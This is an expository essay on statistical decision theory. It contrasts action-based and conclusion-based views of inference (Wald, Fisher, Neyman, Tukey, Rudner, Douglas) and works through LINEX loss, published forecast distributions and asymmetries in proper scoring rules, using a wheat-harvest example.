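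Suppose Ann and Beth are both offered a bet that the value is above 100, which Ann considers 50% likely and Beth 16%. If Ann had recorded her caution as a belief, she would turn down good bets that have nothing to do with her original costs. People use the same belief for many decisions with different costs. Reading Gibbs posteriors as decision rules avoids this problem, but only by giving up the claim that they are beliefs.

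### The case for starting from action

Many of the founders of modern statistics built their theories around action. Kyburg, in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, observes that this was deliberate on both sides of the field's main divide. Savage, for the Bayesians, and Jerzy Neyman, who developed the rival theory of hypothesis tests with Egon Pearson, both presented theories of rational behaviour. W. Edwards Deming, in *Probability as a basis for action* (1975), supposes that people carry out every statistical investigation in order to act.

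Peter Whittle put the idea into the title of a 1979 chapter, "Why predict? Prediction as an adjunct to action", which Christoffersen and Diebold cite. On this view, a forecast should be judged only by whether it improves decisions, not by its accuracy or lack of bias. Granger likewise defines the cost of a forecast error as how much worse the resulting decision is than one made with perfect foresight, and the loss function measures this cost.

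QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* sets out a theorem that Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved in the 1950s. If the objective is quadratic and the system responds linearly to decisions, the decision maker can first obtain the best point forecasts and then choose her actions from them. The forecaster needs to know only that the costs are quadratic. With LINEX costs, a forecast of the mean is not enough.

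Wald pointed out that "best" has no meaning until somebody says how bad each error is. In 1939 he wrote that the best rule for accepting hypotheses depends only on the weights given to the errors. Spanos calls this extreme relativism, but a statistician who declines to state a loss and then ranks estimators by mean squared error has still chosen squared error loss. Erich Lehmann, a strong supporter of Wald's approach, warned in 1984 that an arbitrary choice of loss, such as squared error, could badly mislead people about which procedure is better.

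### Fisher's objection and Neyman's reply

R. A. Fisher, who developed much of the theory of significance tests and experimental design, opposed letting the consequences of errors drive scientific inference. In *Statistical methods and scientific induction*, Fisher (1955) complained that statisticians were reinterpreting the tests used in research as acceptance procedures, like a factory's rule for passing or rejecting a batch of goods. The comparison fails in some respects, because a factory makes the same decision repeatedly and knows roughly what each mistake costs, while a researcher cannot list all the ways readers will use a published result or estimate the harm an error would do in each.

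In *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, Neyman (1956) replied that the idea of a cost for faulty judgements came from Laplace and Gauss, not from Russian and American attitudes, as Fisher had suggested. His better reply concerned Fisher's own field trials. Fisher and Frank Yates recommended experiments that varied several treatments at once, such as nitrogen and phosphate, with as few as three replicates or even one. The experimenter tested for an interaction, that is, whether the effect of one treatment depended on the other. If the result was not significant, she reported average effects as though there were no interaction.

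Neyman showed in 1935 that, with three replicates, missed interactions could make thoroughly misleading results far more common than the significance level suggested. Treating a non-significant interaction as zero is a decision, and being wrong has consequences whether or not anyone writes them down. This answers Fisher on the design of experiments, because the number of replicates should depend on how much a missed interaction matters. It does not follow that scientists should adjust their published findings according to how much particular errors would matter to somebody.

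### Tukey's conclusions

Birnbaum (1977) asked in what sense, if any, the results of ordinary data analysis are decisions. *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (Lakens, 2022) summarises an answer that John Tukey had proposed in a 1955 dinner talk and published in 1960. For Tukey, to decide is to act for the present as if something were true. Someone can buy a train ticket for a holiday three months away and also take out life insurance in case she dies tomorrow, without settling which will happen. A conclusion is a statement that scientists reach without considering the consequences and accept until unusually strong evidence turns up against it.

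Decisions and conclusions call for different standards. A 60% chance of being right is enough to accept a bet at even odds, but not enough to put a claim in a textbook. Tukey wanted to keep conclusions because science has no central committee that could collect everyone's evidence and losses from error and then decide. A scientist learns much more from hearing that a colleague considers something established than from hearing that the colleague, with other evidence and other problems, chose to act as if it were true.

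This is a good argument against publishing cost-adjusted numbers as findings, but it is also an argument from consequences, because conclusions need low error rates when many people will build on them. Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, quotes Tukey's admission that statisticians have to choose a procedure for reaching conclusions, and asks whether that choice is itself a decision or a conclusion. Lakens adds that researchers often cannot wait for conclusions. They build on exploratory findings, or they drop an idea after one study with a 20% chance of missing a real effect, because they have other ideas to try.

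### Spanos and the true value

Spanos defends Fisher on different grounds. He argues that estimation should find the true value, and that ranking estimators by their risk over all possible values distracts from this. His example is an estimator that ignores the data and always reports 7,405,926. It is admissible under squared error because no other estimator can match its zero risk when the true value is 7,405,926.

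Like an earlier example, this shows that admissibility is a very weak requirement. It is not an argument against minimising expected loss under a belief. For someone whose belief has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the expected squared error is about 55 trillion for reporting 7,405,926 and 100 for reporting the mean.

Spanos would rather require consistency, which means that the estimate converges to the true value as data accumulate. For a normal mean, a LINEX estimate computed from an ordinary posterior is consistent, but an estimate fitted by minimizing LINEX loss over the data is not. His requirement therefore allows researchers to use the loss function when choosing which number to report, but it counts against fitting with that loss when the aim is to learn the mean.

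### Inductive risk

Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about accepting hypotheses. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, claims that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Because evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

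We can write the threshold down. Let p be the probability of the hypothesis, C₁ the cost of accepting it if it is false, and C₂ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p)C₁ < pC₂, or p > C₁/(C₁ + C₂)

If wrongly passing the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 0.999. For belt buckles, a ratio of 4 gives a threshold of 0.8. The baker's quantile came from the same calculation.

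Rudner's conclusion that scientists must make value judgements assumes that they accept and reject hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956) argued that they do neither. They can report probabilities and let whoever has to act set the threshold for acting. A doctor treating a dying patient and a regulator assessing a headache pill may rely on the same study of a drug's toxicity, and no single threshold is right for both.

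Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a value judgement. This argument is logically weak, because someone can be 90% confident of rain without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence.

The argument is stronger as a practical point. A published probability depends on which data the scientist discarded, which model she used and when she stopped checking, and mistakes in those choices have consequences too. If the threshold for releasing a drug is 0.999, a mistake that turns 0.998 into 0.9995 releases a drug that should have stayed in the laboratory. The same mistake makes no difference to the belt buckles, because their threshold is lower. The consequences of errors are therefore a reason to work out some probabilities more carefully than others, but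 not to shift them up or down.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas abandons the idea that values should stay out of scientific reasoning. But she separates two roles for them, as the philosopher Kevin Elliott (2011) explains. Values have a direct role when they are themselves reasons to accept a claim, and an indirect role when they only affect how much evidence a scientist requires. For example, a scientist who demands more evidence that a drug is safe because a mistake would kill people is using values indirectly, while one who calls the drug safe because the manufacturer needs the income is using them directly. Those who draw this distinction generally allow values only the indirect role in the central parts of scientific reasoning.

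The same distinction is useful for estimates, where it can be measured. A LINEX correction shrinks as better evidence reduces uncertainty, so an adjustment that stays the same as uncertainty falls is not a response to the risk of error. Some tests of deliberately biased forecasts rely on this difference.

### Two users of one forecast

Suppose an institute's forecast of a region's wheat harvest, in thousands of tonnes, is a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. A miller who sells flour in advance loses more if her estimate of the harvest is too high, so her a is 0.1. A grain store that hires space in advance loses more if its estimate is too low, so its a is −0.1. The estimate that minimizes expected loss is 95 for the miller and 105 for the store. The table gives their expected losses, with b = 1.

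| What the institute publishes | Miller | Grain store |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.50 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 105 | 1.22 | 0.50 |
| The whole distribution | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the institute must publish a single number and its readers can only act on it, 100 is the fairest choice, but it leaves both users with an expected loss 30% higher than necessary. As in the earlier normal example, this excess loss rises steeply as the loss function becomes more asymmetric.

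*The analogy between decision and inference* criticises most theories of inference for treating the subject as a set of "one person games", in which an investigator seeks the best conclusion from her own point of view. A practising statistician also has to convince other people. If the institute's statistician shared the miller's costs, she could follow the three premises correctly, publish 95 and cause trouble for the grain store. If she published the distribution instead, each user could work out her own number. For a normal forecast, she would need to publish only the mean and the standard deviation.

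### What it takes to report a distribution

The advice to publish distributions is sound but less simple than the table suggests. Under Granger's theorem, users of the true distribution have the lowest expected cost, but nobody has that distribution, and Granger notes that the theorem doesn't show how large the benefit is. In practice a forecaster models some features, perhaps the mean and standard deviation, and assumes the rest, such as a normal shape. The result may be good enough for a user who needs the median but useless for one who depends on the tails. In an earlier example, replacing a normal forecast with a Student's t of the same centre and scale changed the LINEX estimate from 95 to minus infinity.

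Deming held that no one can compute the risk of a wrong decision when a study is meant to guide action on future patients or products. In a study of an existing population, by contrast, a larger sample can reduce the sampling error to any level. His objection is awkward for the argument from action because he firmly accepts its first premise. He overstates the difficulty, since forecasters can compare the distributions they predicted with what happened, but this check covers only the conditions in the record.

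A separate distribution for each quantity may also be too little. Granger points out that a user whose costs depend on more than one future value needs the joint distribution. Suppose the institute publishes the same forecast for each of the next two harvests, and the miller signs a contract that depends on their total. If the two harvests are independent, the variance of the total is 200 and her best estimate is 190. If they rise and fall together exactly, the variance is 400 and her best estimate is 180.

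Readers such as the miller also have to know their own costs and minimise an expected loss, and a busy reader may simply use the middle of the distribution. A list of percentiles would take little effort to provide and would help many people, because anyone whose costs rise at one constant rate for overestimates and another for underestimates can read the answer directly from it.

### Scores for distributions are asymmetric too

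Forecasters also have to judge whose distributions are good, and they use scoring rules to do it. They want these rules to be proper, which means that no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution. Logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss is the integral of the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome.

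A proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but properness does not determine how the rule ranks two wrong distributions. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that many popular proper rules favour errors in one direction. The table compares two forecasts of the wheat harvest that have the right mean but standard deviations of 20 and 5 instead of the true 10. Each cell gives the extra expected loss compared with the true distribution, and only cells in the same row are comparable. The last two rows give this extra loss for LINEX users who trust a wrong forecast.

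| Measure | Forecast too wide (20) | Forecast too narrow (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| CRP loss | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Quadratic loss on the density | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| LINEX user, a = 0.1 or −0.1 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| LINEX user, a = 0.3 or −0.3 | 12.5 | 24.8 |

Expected logarithmic loss is lower for the forecast that is too wide, and expected CRP loss is lower for the one that is too narrow. Under CRP loss, the extra loss is a distance between two distributions that does not depend on their order and doubles if all the numbers double. The distance between standard deviations of 20 and 10 is therefore twice the distance between 10 and 5. The same argument applies to stretching or shrinking any distribution, so expected CRP loss is always lower for the narrow forecast. Expected quadratic loss is always lower for the wide one. For logarithmic loss, the result depends on the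 family of distributions.

The effect appears in real forecasts. Buchweitz and colleagues scored ten leading forecasters of US Covid-19 deaths by logarithmic loss and by CRP loss. Each of the four with the widest forecasts ranked at least as high under logarithmic loss as under CRP loss, and two places higher on average. Each of the four with the narrowest forecasts did at least as well under CRP loss. They also altered temperature forecasts from 30 climate models. When they replaced forecasts that were too wide with ones that were too narrow by the same factor, the average extra CRP loss fell for all 30 models. Replacing forecasts that were too narrow with ones that were too wide by the same factor lowered the average extra logarithmic loss for all 30.

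Forecasters may respond to these preferences. Suppose the wheat forecaster's data imply a standard deviation of 10, but she suspects that conditions have changed and that it is now 5 or 20, with equal probability. If she has to publish a normal distribution with mean 100, the best standard deviation to announce is about 14.6 under logarithmic loss and 11.5 under CRP loss. Buchweitz and colleagues call this hedging, and say that it undermines the common claim that proper rules reward honesty. The claim still holds if she can state her whole belief, because announcing an equal mixture of the two normal distributions is best under both rules. But few forecasters can put all their doubts about a model into a distribution.

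The last two rows of the table show that no general-purpose score can replace the users' costs. The narrow forecast is much better for the user with mild asymmetry, but the wide one is better for the user with strong asymmetry. A user who knows her costs should score each forecaster by the losses she would have had from following the forecasts.

### Unknown, disputed and self-serving costs

Often nobody knows the costs. Granger admits that forecasters know little about cost functions in practice, and critics conclude that inference based on them is based on guesses. But not knowing the costs is not evidence that they are symmetric. Someone who has to act can at least compute her estimate at both ends of a plausible range for the LINEX parameter *a* and check whether her plans would change.

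When choosing between two actions, it helps to calculate how much worse one error must be than the other to change which action is better. Suppose the probability that a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxin is 2%. Withholding it is better if wrongly releasing it is more than 49 times as bad as wrongly withholding it. Someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad and someone who thinks it is 10,000 times as bad would both withhold the drug, despite their different values. If further tests lower the probability to 0.5%, the threshold rises to 199 times, and only the second person would still withhold it.

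Esarey proposes reserving the term "scientific conclusion" for a hypothesis that an overwhelming majority of scientists would choose to accept on the evidence, even though their standards differ. This defines Tukey's category in terms of costs without requiring anyone to agree on them. Oddly, it also means that a finding could stop being a conclusion because scientists' values had changed, even if the evidence had not.

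The most serious worry is that people will choose the costs of errors to suit themselves. An adviser who wants a lower harvest forecast can claim that overestimates are terrible and call the result rational. But if she states her loss function separately, readers can challenge it. To move the forecast from 100 to 90, she needs a = 0.2, which makes an overestimate of 10 nearly four times as bad as an underestimate of 10. The miller and the grain store can judge that claim. Rudner similarly thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make.

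This protection works only if the costs stay separate from the probabilities. When the adviser publishes a distribution and a loss, readers can check the distribution against later harvests and substitute their own loss if they reject hers. If she used the loss to form the distribution, readers cannot remove its effect unless she discloses how she did it.
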